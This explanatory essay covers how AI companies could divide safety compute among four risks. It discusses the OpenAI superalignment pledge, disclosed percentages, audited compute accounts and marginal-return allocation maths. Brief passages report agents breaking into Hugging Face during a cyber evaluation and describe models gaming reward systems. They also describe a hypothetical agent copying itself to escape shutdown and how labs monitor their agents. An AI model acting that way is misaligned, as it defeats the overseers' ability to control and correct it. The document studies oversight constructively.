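# Dividing a fixed AI safety compute budget among misuse, misinformation, economic disruption and loss of control

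## The allocation question and what safety compute is used for

Compute is the computing power, supplied by specialised chips, that AI companies use to train models, serve customers and run experiments. Safety compute is the part a company uses to reduce risks from AI, through research, testing or running safeguards. Once a company has fixed the size of that part, it still has to decide how to divide it among four risks: misuse, misinformation, economic disruption and loss of control.

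Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The president of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to the research group Epoch AI; even one percent of that is $500 million.

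### The 2023 pledge

The allocation question goes back to 5 July 2023, when OpenAI announced a new team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to align superintelligence. This meant making AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes OpenAI's compute pledge in two ways. In the opening lines, OpenAI promises "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to "this effort", meaning the team. Further down, the same 20 percent is for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" over the next four years, and OpenAI expects many teams to contribute.

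The difference matters for checking the pledge, because under the second wording work outside the new team could count towards the total. The timing was also unclear. According to a source in Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20 percent in each of four years, 5 percent a year, or a little at first and most of it in the fourth year. Kahn's sources also said that OpenAI never fulfilled the pledge. The phrase "secured to date" ties the amount to the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's data-centre capacity roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. If its secured compute grew at the same rate, a fifth of the 2023 stock would have been about 2 percent of the stock two years later.

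OpenAI described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on other risks, which it listed as misuse, economic disruption, disinformation, bias and discrimination, and addiction and overreliance. It gave no compute figure for any of these. The announcement says alignment needed new research because existing methods depend on people supervising the model, and people will not be able to supervise a system much smarter than they are. That is a reason for giving alignment some compute, but it doesn't determine whether the share should be a fifth or a tenth, or how much the other risks should get.

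### The four risks

Misuse means people deliberately using AI to do serious harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks or making weapons. For example, a gang might use a model to find a flaw in a hospital's network and then lock staff out of patient records. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says frontier models can find critical software vulnerabilities at large scale, which increases the risk to hospitals and the energy grid. Defenders can use the same ability. According to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), defenders directed Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software before attackers could exploit them.

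Misinformation covers false or misleading content, and manipulation of opinion, produced or spread with AI. An example would be a fake recording of a candidate conceding defeat, released on the morning of a vote, that keeps some of the candidate's supporters at home. In 2023 OpenAI used the term "disinformation", which usually means falsehoods spread on purpose. Misinformation also includes honest errors, such as a chatbot giving voters the wrong polling date. The forger is also misusing AI in the everyday sense, but sorting by the kind of harm puts the forgery under misinformation and leaves attacks and weapons under misuse.

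Economic disruption is harm to workers and markets that occurs when AI changes or replaces work faster than people can adjust. For example, a translation agency might switch to a model within a year, and one of its translators might run out of savings before she can retrain. This can happen even if nobody intends harm and the model works as its developers hoped. Anthropic (2026) lists the spread of AI through the economy as one of the four research areas of its in-house institute, alongside security threats.

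Loss of control means AI systems acting against their developers' intentions in ways people cannot correct. These systems are mostly agents, models that take actions on a computer over many steps. One example would be an agent that copied itself onto machines outside the company's reach and kept running after its developers tried to shut it down. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that models already have superhuman abilities at breaking into and out of computer systems (Fortune, 2026). Acting against developers' intentions is not enough to count as loss of control; people must also be unable to correct the system. An agent that deletes the wrong files has malfunctioned, but if engineers can restore the files and retrain the model, they have not lost control of it. At the extreme, OpenAI's 2023 announcement mentions the disempowerment of humanity or even human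 extinction. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models the danger as an "absorbing" state, one that the world cannot leave once it has entered.

### Four uses of safety compute

Some safety research involves training models. Testing whether a method detects dangerous models requires a dangerous model, so OpenAI planned in 2023 to deliberately train misaligned models and confirm that its techniques detected the worst kinds of misalignment. Such experiments use chips much as ordinary model development does, with repeated training runs under different conditions.

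Evaluations test an existing model. They mostly need inference, which means running a trained model to get its output. An evaluator may send a model thousands of prompts, or set an agent to work for hours in a simulated company network. OpenAI's plan included automating the search for problematic behaviour and for problematic patterns inside the model that might not show in its behaviour.

Safeguards on live traffic check requests and replies while people use the product. A classifier, often a smaller model, reads each one and blocks those that would help with, for example, a biological weapon. It protects only the traffic that goes through it, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in that coverage. Companies also monitor their own agents this way. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese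 news report, gives Anthropic's figures for two such monitors. One checks actions before agents carry them out, and in August 2026 it blocked about 0.002 percent of more than a billion decisions. The other reads what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly 50 reach a human reviewer, so almost all of the reading uses compute rather than staff time.

The newest use is running AI agents that do the research themselves. In 2023, OpenAI said its goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company as delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. By August 2026, Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from under 1 percent in February, according to IT之家. AI-driven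 research used about 12 percent of the company's research and development compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Both figures cover AI research in general, so neither measures how much safety research the agents do.

This work doesn't have to involve the company's own models. The think tank IFP distinguishes research that directly improves model safety from research that makes society more resilient, and searching for software flaws is the second kind. The distinction matters especially for economic disruption. A classifier can recognise a request for a pathogen recipe, but it can't detect that a firm is replacing its translators with a model, because the firm's requests are ordinary.

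### Research costs and running costs

Once a company's researchers have found a way to detect deception in an AI model, they can apply it to later models without repeating every experiment. Gan treats safety knowledge as a stock that lowers the danger at every later date, and assumes in the baseline analysis that this stock never decays. Real findings may become less useful over time, since a method that works on one generation of AI models can fail on the next. Gan also tests versions in which knowledge loses value.

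A safeguard on live traffic uses compute on every request. A useful measure of this is monitoring overhead, the compute used to monitor a system as a share of the compute the system itself uses. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies publish audited accounts of their compute, and they illustrate the idea with two invented sets of accounts. In the first, serving customers takes 19 percent of a company's compute and safeguard classifiers take 4 percent. In the second, the company has moved compute from research to serving customers, and these shares rise to 51 and 11 percent. The monitoring overhead is a little over a fifth in both.

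A fixed budget turns this into a squeeze. Write *B* for total safety compute, *U* for the compute that serves customers and *m* for the monitoring overhead. What remains for research and testing is

*R* = *B* − *mU*.

If *B* is 15 percent of the company's compute, the classifiers leave 11 percentage points for everything else under Larsen and Dean's first set of accounts, and 4 under the second. Research would lose almost two-thirds of its compute without anyone having decided that it mattered less. The company can counter this by spending on research that lowers *m*. In the second case, a classifier that did the same job with half the compute would free 5.5 points for as long as traffic stayed at the same level.

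Evaluations fall between the two kinds of compute use because they are repeated for each new model or major update but do not grow with the number of requests. Research agents count as research because, although they use a lot of compute, the company chooses how long to run them.

### How compute differs from money

A company can easily move compute from one use to another. Anthropic calls its own compute "a single, fungible pool" in a filing that Gan quotes. But compute cannot pay a salary, fund a retraining scheme or change a law, as many of the obvious remedies for economic disruption require.

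Anthropic states that demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity. A company in that position could partly get around a fixed compute budget by using its safety compute to serve more customers and spending the revenue on people, but its commitment would then be one of cash rather than compute. Anthropic also could not easily cancel the chips and keep the money, because it buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments made well in advance.

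Compute is also worth little without researchers. Each input is only as useful as the other allows, argues Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*: without compute, researchers cannot test their ideas, and without researchers there are no good experiments for the chips to run. One model that Tadepalli uses, from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, makes progress in AI software proportional to

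(labour)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45.

Under that formula, doubling compute with the same staff raises progress by about 37 percent, and doubling both inputs doubles it. The formula describes AI research as a whole, and safety research may respond differently. Compute can also be in short supply. The superalignment team had about 25 people, and a source told Kahn that lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. Outside the companies, the Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* gives researchers free access to 80 GPUs, because useful safety work often requires advanced models that are expensive to run.

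AI agents are weakening the claim that compute cannot make up for a shortage of staff. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that more compute now means more AI researchers as well as more experiments in parallel. A company short of alignment researchers could therefore use compute to do some of their work. It is much less clear that this helps when what is missing is a legislature's vote or a displaced worker's income. An agent can draft a wage-insurance bill, but a legislature still has to pass and fund it.

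Unspent money can be saved for later, but unused chip time is lost. Leaving a hundred chips idle for thirty days wastes 72,000 chip-hours. This is a reason not to divide the budget equally among the four areas by default. If the people working on economic disruption have only a few projects that need chips, most of their share will go to waste unless the company reassigns it. Kahn reports that OpenAI reassessed its compute budgets every three months and that researchers could ask for extra capacity in between, so in practice a company makes this decision repeatedly.

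Compute has an advantage over money and staff because outsiders can check how much is used. Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as quoted by Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. But compute use is a poor guide to effort. Anthropic cautions, according to IT之家, that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so its share of compute does not measure how much safety work is done. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) treats work that needs little computation as negligible. That is sensible for limiting the compute that makes AI more capable, but it would be misleading when dividing a safety budget among four risks. A team of labour economists with a large payroll might use very little compute, so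 a company that gave economic disruption 2 percent of its safety compute might still take the problem very seriously.

### What any answer needs

How to divide the budget depends on the probability and severity of each harm, and on the marginal return, which is the reduction in expected harm from the next unit of compute rather than the average unit. A larger risk can have a lower marginal return. Suppose one risk has an expected harm of 1,000 units, of which the next million chip-hours would remove 0.1 percent, and another has an expected harm of 100 units, of which the same hours would remove 2 percent. The hours would prevent 1 unit of harm in the first case and 2 in the second, so they should go to the smaller risk, at least until returns there diminish.

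The remaining difficulty, which the word "units" obscures, is how to compare unlike harms. Misuse may kill people, economic disruption takes away their livelihoods, misinformation can corrupt an election, and loss of control might leave humanity with no future. Gan's model avoids this problem because it contains only one catastrophe and addresses whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from research that makes AI more capable. A company that divides its safety compute among four risks has to decide how bad a lost job is relative to a lost life, and how either compares with a small change in the chance of extinction. Two people who agreed on every forecast and experimental result could still weigh these harms differently, and would then divide the same compute differently.

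## What companies disclose about their safety compute

No major AI company appears to have published a breakdown of its safety compute by type of risk. As of early December 2026, outsiders have a few percentages from OpenAI and Anthropic, each measured against a different total. The topics of a company's published research and the dangers named in its policies indicate its priorities, but not how much compute each priority gets.

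### Whether OpenAI kept its pledge

OpenAI disbanded the superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, after both of its leaders left. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though the team's compute budget never came close to 20 percent. Managers also routinely refused when the team asked for extra capacity between quarterly budget rounds. Leike wrote after resigning that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

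Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then stopped working at the company. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. According to the sources, Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute, which suggests that office politics partly determined how much compute OpenAI gave to work on loss of control.

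OpenAI did not comment to Kahn, but later in 2024, in response to questions from a group of US senators, it said that it was keeping the pledge and had always meant it to cover safety work across the company rather than one team. Both wordings of the 2023 announcement had reserved the compute for aligning superintelligence, which is work on loss of control. OpenAI's answer to the senators referred to AI safety in general, which could include work on misuse, such as classifiers that block requests for weapons advice.

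In 2026, after an 18-month investigation, The New Yorker reported that the team received only 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, according to the summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. If that means 1 to 2 percent of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, the team got at most a tenth of the promised amount. But it could also mean a share of OpenAI's total at the time. If that total tripled within a year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for data-centre capacity, 1.7 percent of the new total would equal about 5 percent of the old one, which would fit the 5-percent-a-year reading of the pledge.

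There is strong evidence that the team got much less compute than it asked for. It is less clear whether OpenAI has broken the pledge as the company now describes it. The four years run until July 2027, and the answer depends on how much compute other teams have used, which OpenAI does not appear to have published.

### Anthropic's 6 percent

In a more recent estimate, published on 17 September 2026, Anthropic said safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes. The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee its agents.

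The 6 percent is a share of Anthropic's research and development compute only. That total excludes the compute that serves customers, and presumably the classifiers that check customers' requests, since these run alongside the product. An outsider can't convert the figure into a share of all Anthropic's compute without knowing how large those uses are.

In Larsen and Dean's proposal, the invented accounts of a company that has not slowed its research put 64 percent of compute into research that makes AI more capable, 4 percent into other research and 4 percent into safeguard classifiers. The other research is about 6 percent of the research total, the same as Anthropic's figure. If all of it is safety research, a measure confined to research would miss half of the company's safety compute, because it would leave out the classifiers. Anthropic's real proportions may be quite different.

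A single week is also a short sample, since a company may use far more safety compute in a week of heavy testing before a model's release than in the week after. Anthropic has said it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, who would verify figures like these. It also expects the figures to change if AI companies agree to slow down together.

### OpenAI's monitoring overhead

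In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI responded by monitoring more of its models' activity during training and testing. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference it covers.

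The monitoring starts with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine what the agent did, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

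This monitoring covers all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which a model at least as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, a stronger model that OpenAI was then preparing, it covers all inference with tools. A spokesperson said that the 20 percent figure reflects internal research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The figure therefore can't be used to estimate the compute needed to check customers' requests. OpenAI says that even within research, the overhead varies substantially by type of work.

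The 20 percent overhead is not enough to work out what share of its total compute OpenAI spends on monitoring, because that share also depends on how much compute the monitored inference uses. A 20 percent overhead comes to 6 percent of a company's total compute if the monitored inference uses 30 percent of that total, and 1 percent if it uses 5 percent.

| Figure | What it covers | Total behind the percentage | Period |
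|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 percent (New Yorker) | OpenAI's superalignment team | OpenAI's compute, either in July 2023 or at the time | July 2023 to May 2024 |
| 6 percent (Anthropic) | Safety work of all kinds | Anthropic's AI research and development compute | 13 to 20 July 2026 |
| 20 percent (OpenAI) | Monitoring of models during research | The inference compute under monitoring | August 2026 |

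These numbers do not show that OpenAI spends more than three times as much on safety as Anthropic, or that it raised its own spending tenfold between 2024 and 2026. The percentages also differ in what a decrease means. If OpenAI builds a monitor that works equally well but uses less compute, its overhead falls with no loss of safety, whereas a fall in the share for alignment research would usually mean less research.

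The two OpenAI figures mostly concern loss of control. The superalignment team worked on that risk, and OpenAI's monitors mostly address it too, by looking for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts by models to defeat safeguards. Anthropic's 6 percent can't be matched to a risk, because it could be almost all alignment research or almost all work on misuse.

### Evidence from publications

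One substitute for a breakdown is to count what companies publish. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, then used a language model to classify each by its title as safety, capabilities or something else. The estimated safety share rose over time at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic, though the uncertainty ranges for the three companies overlapped or nearly did.

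When Finke reposted the analysis on a forum, readers found problems with it. Anthropic publishes many alignment posts on a separate site that Finke had not searched, which could explain some of the apparent fall. Google DeepMind publishes much scientific work unrelated to its chatbots, which lowers its safety share. Companies also rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable, so safety makes up a larger share of their published research than of all their research. One reader concluded that the question cannot be answered from public data. Finke had already warned that the count weights every publication equally, regardless of effort. Even a perfect count would not help much with the four risks, because it separates safety from capabilities but not one risk from another.

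Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, came closer to a count by topic. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI that five large AI companies and six US universities produced between January 2020 and March 2025, and classed 1,178 as safety or reliability research. They sorted these into eight categories with the help of a language model, and also searched titles and abstracts for keywords. They found that corporate research increasingly focused on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4 percent of corporate papers, compared with 6 percent of academic ones, dealt with a group of high-stakes subjects that included misinformation and persuasion.

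The same group also included medical and financial uses, hallucinations and copyright, so misinformation's share was probably well under 4 percent. The keyword searches did not cover jobs or wages, so readers can learn little about economic disruption from the results. Strauss and colleagues use "alignment" for the fine-tuning and human feedback that companies apply after a model's initial training. Much of that work makes chatbots more helpful and polite, so readers cannot treat the papers on alignment as papers on loss of control.

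Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives for the gap, since companies have reasons not to investigate or publicise harms from their own products. This is plausible, but it's hard to tell from publications whether companies aren't doing the research or aren't publishing it. A company might, for example, measure how persuasive its chatbot is and keep the result to itself. The researchers also left out system cards, the documents companies release with new models, where they report many of their safety tests.

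A more basic problem with using papers to measure compute is that some research needs far more compute than other research. An experiment that trains dozens of deliberately misaligned models might use more than all the papers a company has published on misinformation combined.

### Evidence from company policies

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. The first version, published in December 2023, tracked four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability of models to act autonomously. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025 and said it would deal with that risk in other ways, including by limiting political campaigning with its products and investigating misuse.

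The framework's categories affect compute because a finding in one of them can trigger extra work. When OpenAI determined on 7 August 2026 that Astra might have reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, it extended monitoring to all of Astra's inference with tools. Findings about a model's powers of persuasion have not been able to trigger extra work in this way since April 2025, when OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI may still spend compute on persuasion outside the framework, so the removal does not prove that spending fell, but work on persuasion now has to compete for compute without a formal threshold to support it.

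Anthropic's policies also emphasize misuse and loss of control. Its policy proposal lists cyberattacks and loss of control among the three risks that automated AI research could amplify. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a completed goal on chemical and biological weapons. The company had offered rewards to outsiders who found ways past its safeguards, and hundreds of people took part. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method at least as good as all of them together. It finished an automated system in October, almost three months early. This is a rare case in which outsiders can connect safety work that uses compute to a single risk, though how well such safeguards work is a separate question.

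Economic disruption is one of four research areas at Anthropic's in-house institute, but that doesn't mean it gets a quarter of the budget.

On this evidence, the two companies give more attention to misuse and loss of control than to misinformation, but outsiders cannot estimate even roughly how large the difference in compute is.

### A proposal for audited compute accounts

Better figures may come from efforts to slow AI development. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, wants companies to delay AI reaching a given level of ability. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any such plan requires companies to report how they use their compute and auditors to check the reports. Otherwise, a company could continue restricted work on unmonitored chips. Larsen and Dean propose four steps for producing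 these reports.

The company first logs every job on its chips in a database. Each entry lists the job's GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), details such as who ran the job and which chips it used, and one of four labels: research and development, inference for outside users, inference for staff, or monitoring. The entry for a monitoring job also identifies the job it monitors, so an auditor could calculate monitoring overhead directly from the log.

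The company next converts hours on different chips into a common unit and estimates how much of its compute sat idle. It then sorts its computing jobs, partly with AI and partly by hand, into those that advance AI capabilities and those that don't.

The company would then publish the results, perhaps every two weeks. The report would contain the percentages, the method behind them, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish this where false statements carry a penalty. They suggest starting with the safety framework that companies must publish under California's SB 53, and moving later to financial disclosures.

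Finally, an independent auditor verifies the report. Lifland says auditors must confirm that the compute they can see follows the claimed allocation and that the company has no hidden compute. Larsen and Dean concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown if companies are trying hard to cheat. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent with additional measures.

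Readers may still see little of the evidence. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had unusually good access for an outside reviewer when it wrote *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. An auditor of compute might face the same restriction and publish a percentage that readers had to take on trust. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists METR as one of four organisations in a programme that began in November 2026. The programme's assessors evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring, which is a different job from checking compute accounts.

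### Separating safety from capabilities

Larsen and Dean count work as capabilities if it improves AI's abilities at all, even if it also makes AI safer. Westover and Sheffield explain why a definition used to restrict capabilities work should be broad. Restricting the work it covers has to slow AI progress substantially, even if companies relabel their projects to get around it, and experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity. Counting everything an AI company does would meet these requirements, but Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition, partly so that companies can use the rest of their compute to improve safety. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities than leave out capabilities work.

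Larsen and Dean's rule is sensible for slowing AI down, but it makes the non-capabilities figure a poor measure of safety compute. Westover and Sheffield's non-capabilities total can include narrow product development, and under the rule it excludes safety research with useful side effects. For example, OpenAI says it is training models to be more honest about their actions and limitations, and to exploit weaknesses in their reward systems less often. This training would count as capabilities work because it probably also makes the models better products, whereas a classifier that blocks questions about pathogens does not.

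The accounts would therefore tend to understate spending on loss of control compared with misuse. Rules that use the accounts could distort them further. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project also proposes a minimum share of compute for transparent safety research. A company close to the minimum would have a reason to count borderline projects as safety research.

### Showing the split by risk

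Larsen and Dean's published categories already separate out one item, safeguard classifiers, which they define as monitors that check for misuse. To show the rest, companies would need to label every safety job with the risk it addresses and whether it also advances capabilities. OpenAI's honesty training could then appear under loss of control and still count towards a limit on capabilities.

Companies would also need a rule for reporting work that addresses several risks. Suppose researchers spend 100,000 GPU-hours on tools for reading a model's internal activity. The tools might reveal that a user is seeking help with a weapon or that the model is deceiving its developers. The company could assign all the hours to the main purpose, divide them by guesswork or report them as shared. Reporting them as shared seems most honest, but a company that reported most of its hours this way would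 reveal very little about how it divides compute among the risks.

Some safety compute might not be reported as safety compute. If a company gave labour economists free access to its models, it would probably log their use as inference for outside users, and its public report would count that use under serving customers. The report would then understate the compute devoted to economic disruption. A separate label for donated compute would fix this.

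The random sample of projects could provide a rough split without new labels, since readers could sort the descriptions by risk themselves. If 60 percent of the sampled kind of compute went to loss of control, a reader's estimate from one report's 30 descriptions would usually fall within about 18 percentage points of the truth. A risk that received 2 percent of the compute would be absent from about 55 percent of reports (0.98^30). A year of fortnightly reports would contain 780 descriptions, which would narrow the margin to between 3 and 4 points, and the small risk would appear about 16 times. But the sample would leave out safeguard classifiers and any safety research that the company had counted as capabilities.

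Auditing a split by risk would also require more precision than auditing a slowdown. In Larsen and Dean's example, capabilities research takes 64 percent of the company's compute, and an auditor with an error of 6 percent of total compute could easily detect a cut to 20 percent. But that error is larger than the 4 percent that goes to other research, and each of the four risks would get only part of that 4 percent.

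## The mathematics of marginal returns

### The equal-marginal-return rule

Suppose a company has divided its safety compute between misuse and loss of control, and the last chip-hour spent on misuse prevents three times as much expected harm as the last one spent on loss of control. The company could prevent more harm with the same budget by moving a chip-hour from loss of control to misuse. If returns diminish, each such move lowers the marginal return on misuse and raises it on loss of control, until the two are equal. A company therefore prevents the most harm with a fixed budget when the last chip-hour prevents the same amount of harm in every area that receives compute. The economist Hermann Heinrich Gossen published the same rule for consumers in 1854, saying that the last coin spent on each good should bring equal satisfaction.

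To state the rule exactly, let *f*ᵢ(*c*ᵢ) be the expected harm prevented when risk *i* gets *c*ᵢ units of compute. The slope of this curve, *f*ᵢ′(*c*ᵢ), is the marginal return. The company wants the largest possible sum of the *f*ᵢ, subject to the *c*ᵢ adding up to the budget and none of them being negative. If returns diminish on every risk, the best division meets two conditions:

*f*ᵢ′(*c*ᵢ) = λ for every risk that gets compute

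*f*ᵢ′(0) ≤ λ for every risk that gets none

The number λ is the harm that one more unit of budget would prevent. Under the second condition, a risk gets no budget if the first unit spent on it would prevent less harm than the last unit spent elsewhere.

Neither condition includes the total size of a risk. The largest risk can get little compute if its marginal return is low, either because other people have already done the easy work or because compute does little to reduce that risk.

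### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Few people could say how much expected harm another thousand chip-hours of research on deceptive models would prevent. Grantmakers face the same difficulty with money, and one common response is to break the marginal return into three factors that are easier to estimate. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives a quantitative version of this method, which the grantmaker Coefficient Giving first created:

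importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved

tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources

neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra unit of resources

Multiplying the three factors together cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra unit of compute, which is the marginal return. For example, suppose that solving a problem completely would prevent 600 units of harm, existing effort on it equals 10 units of compute, and each 1 percent increase in effort solves 0.1 percent of it. One extra unit of compute is a 10 percent increase, so it solves about 1 percent of the problem and prevents about 6 units of harm.

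The three factors together determine the marginal return, so the framework adds no information. It is useful only when the factors are easier to judge than the return itself. For example, an alignment researcher might have a rough idea of what doubling the field would achieve but no idea what a thousand chip-hours would. A company that can measure the return directly, for instance by testing how many more attacks a larger classifier blocks, doesn't need the three factors.

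The result also depends on how the company defines each problem. 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to look better than broad ones, and that importance and neglectedness must refer to the same problem. A company would break this rule if it counted all the harm from cyberattacks under importance but left the security industry's work out of existing effort, which would make the risk look both huge and neglected.

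The estimates are rough. 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two points mean a factor of ten. It is reasonably confident that one problem is a better choice than another only if their totals differ by at least four points, a hundredfold difference in marginal return. A method this coarse could help a company rule out a risk, but not decide whether to give it 30 or 40 percent of the compute.

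The framework also gives only the return on the next unit of effort at the current level. That is enough for one person choosing a career, whose work hardly changes the total. But a company might put several times the existing effort into a risk, so it needs to know how quickly the return falls as effort increases.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

Owen Cotton-Barratt's essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former Oxford research group, offers an answer for research problems that need solving only once and whose difficulty nobody knows even to within a factor of ten. Examples include building an economical fusion reactor and writing a precise description of human values.

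The model assumes that each problem is solved completely once work on it reaches some threshold, and that any work short of the threshold achieves nothing. Nobody knows where the threshold is, so we can only spread probability over a wide range of possible values. As a rough test of this much uncertainty, Cotton-Barratt suggests that no tenfold range, such as 10 to 100 units, should hold more than 30 percent of the probability.

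Belief spread this widely is fairly flat on a logarithmic scale, so Cotton-Barratt treats it as exactly flat between a lowest plausible difficulty *x* and a highest plausible difficulty *y*. The chance of having solved the problem after spending *z* units is then

ln(*z*/*x*) ÷ ln(*y*/*x*).

Every doubling of total effort adds the same chance of success. Suppose researchers have spent 10 units on a problem without solving it, and think it might take up to 10,000. Going from 10 to 20 units gives them a chance of ln 2 ÷ ln 1,000, or about 10 percent. Going from 20 to 40 adds another 10 percentage points but takes twice as much additional effort. The marginal return is therefore proportional to 1/*z*, where *z* is total effort, even though the problem will end up either solved or unsolved.

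This result doesn't depend entirely on the flat distribution. Cotton-Barratt also considers someone who knows nothing about the scale of the problem except that *z* units have failed to solve it. That leads to a Pareto distribution instead, but the chance that the next unit succeeds is again a constant divided by *z*.

In a second essay, Cotton-Barratt shows that the three factors follow from this model. Importance is the benefit of a solution, neglectedness is 1/*z*, and tractability is *p* ÷ ln(*y*/*z*), where *p* is the chance of solving the problem by the time total spending reaches *y*. Because of the logarithm, even large errors about difficulty have a limited effect on the estimated return. Cotton-Barratt's example is fusion, with guesses of $5 billion in annual spending, $1,000 billion in annual benefit and a 50 percent chance of success by the time the world has spent 100 times as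 much as it has already. These give a return of about $22 per dollar. If the multiple were 10,000 instead of 100, the return would still be about $11. A hundredfold error in the benefit or in current spending would change the return a hundredfold.

This gives a company dividing compute a reason to work more on estimating the size of each risk and the effort already going into it than on guessing how hard each problem is. Existing effort can also change in response to the company's decision. Cotton-Barratt assumes that other funders carry on as before, but a government might cut its own testing of AI models if companies did more.

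### Two risks, then three

If returns are logarithmic, the benefit of giving *c* units of compute to a risk is

*w* × ln(1 + *c*/*b*),

where *b* is the existing effort and *w* is the weight of the risk, meaning its importance multiplied by its tractability. The marginal return is *w* ÷ (*b* + *c*). The problem in the earlier example, with 600 units of harm and a tractability of 0.1, has a weight of 60.

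Take an invented company with a budget of 100 units and two risks, with weights of 60 and 30. Each has an existing effort of 10. The rule requires

60 ÷ (10 + *c*₁) = 30 ÷ (10 + *c*₂),

so total effort on the heavier risk must be twice the total on the lighter one. There are 120 units in all, counting the existing effort, which means 80 for one and 40 for the other. Since 10 units are already in place on each, the company gives 70 and 30. The last unit prevents 0.75 units of harm in both cases.

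Each unit of compute prevents an average of about 1.8 units of harm on the heavier risk and 1.4 on the lighter one. A manager who compared these averages would move compute to the heavier risk and prevent less harm overall.

Now suppose others have already put 100 units into the heavier risk instead of 10. Total effort is 210, which should again be divided two to one, into 140 and 70. The company now gives only 40 units to the heavier risk and 60 to the lighter one, because others have already supplied 100 of the 140 units for the heavier risk.

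Under the original figures, a third risk with a weight of 5 and an existing effort of 20 would get no compute. Its first unit would prevent 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25 units of harm, compared with 0.75 for the last unit given to the other two risks. If the company gave it 10 units anyway, perhaps to show that it took the risk seriously, it would prevent about 2 units of harm there and about 8 fewer units on the other two risks. The third risk would start to get compute if its weight rose above 15, its existing effort fell below about 6.7, or the company's budget rose above 340. Beyond that budget, another unit given to the other two risks would prevent less than 0.25 units of harm.

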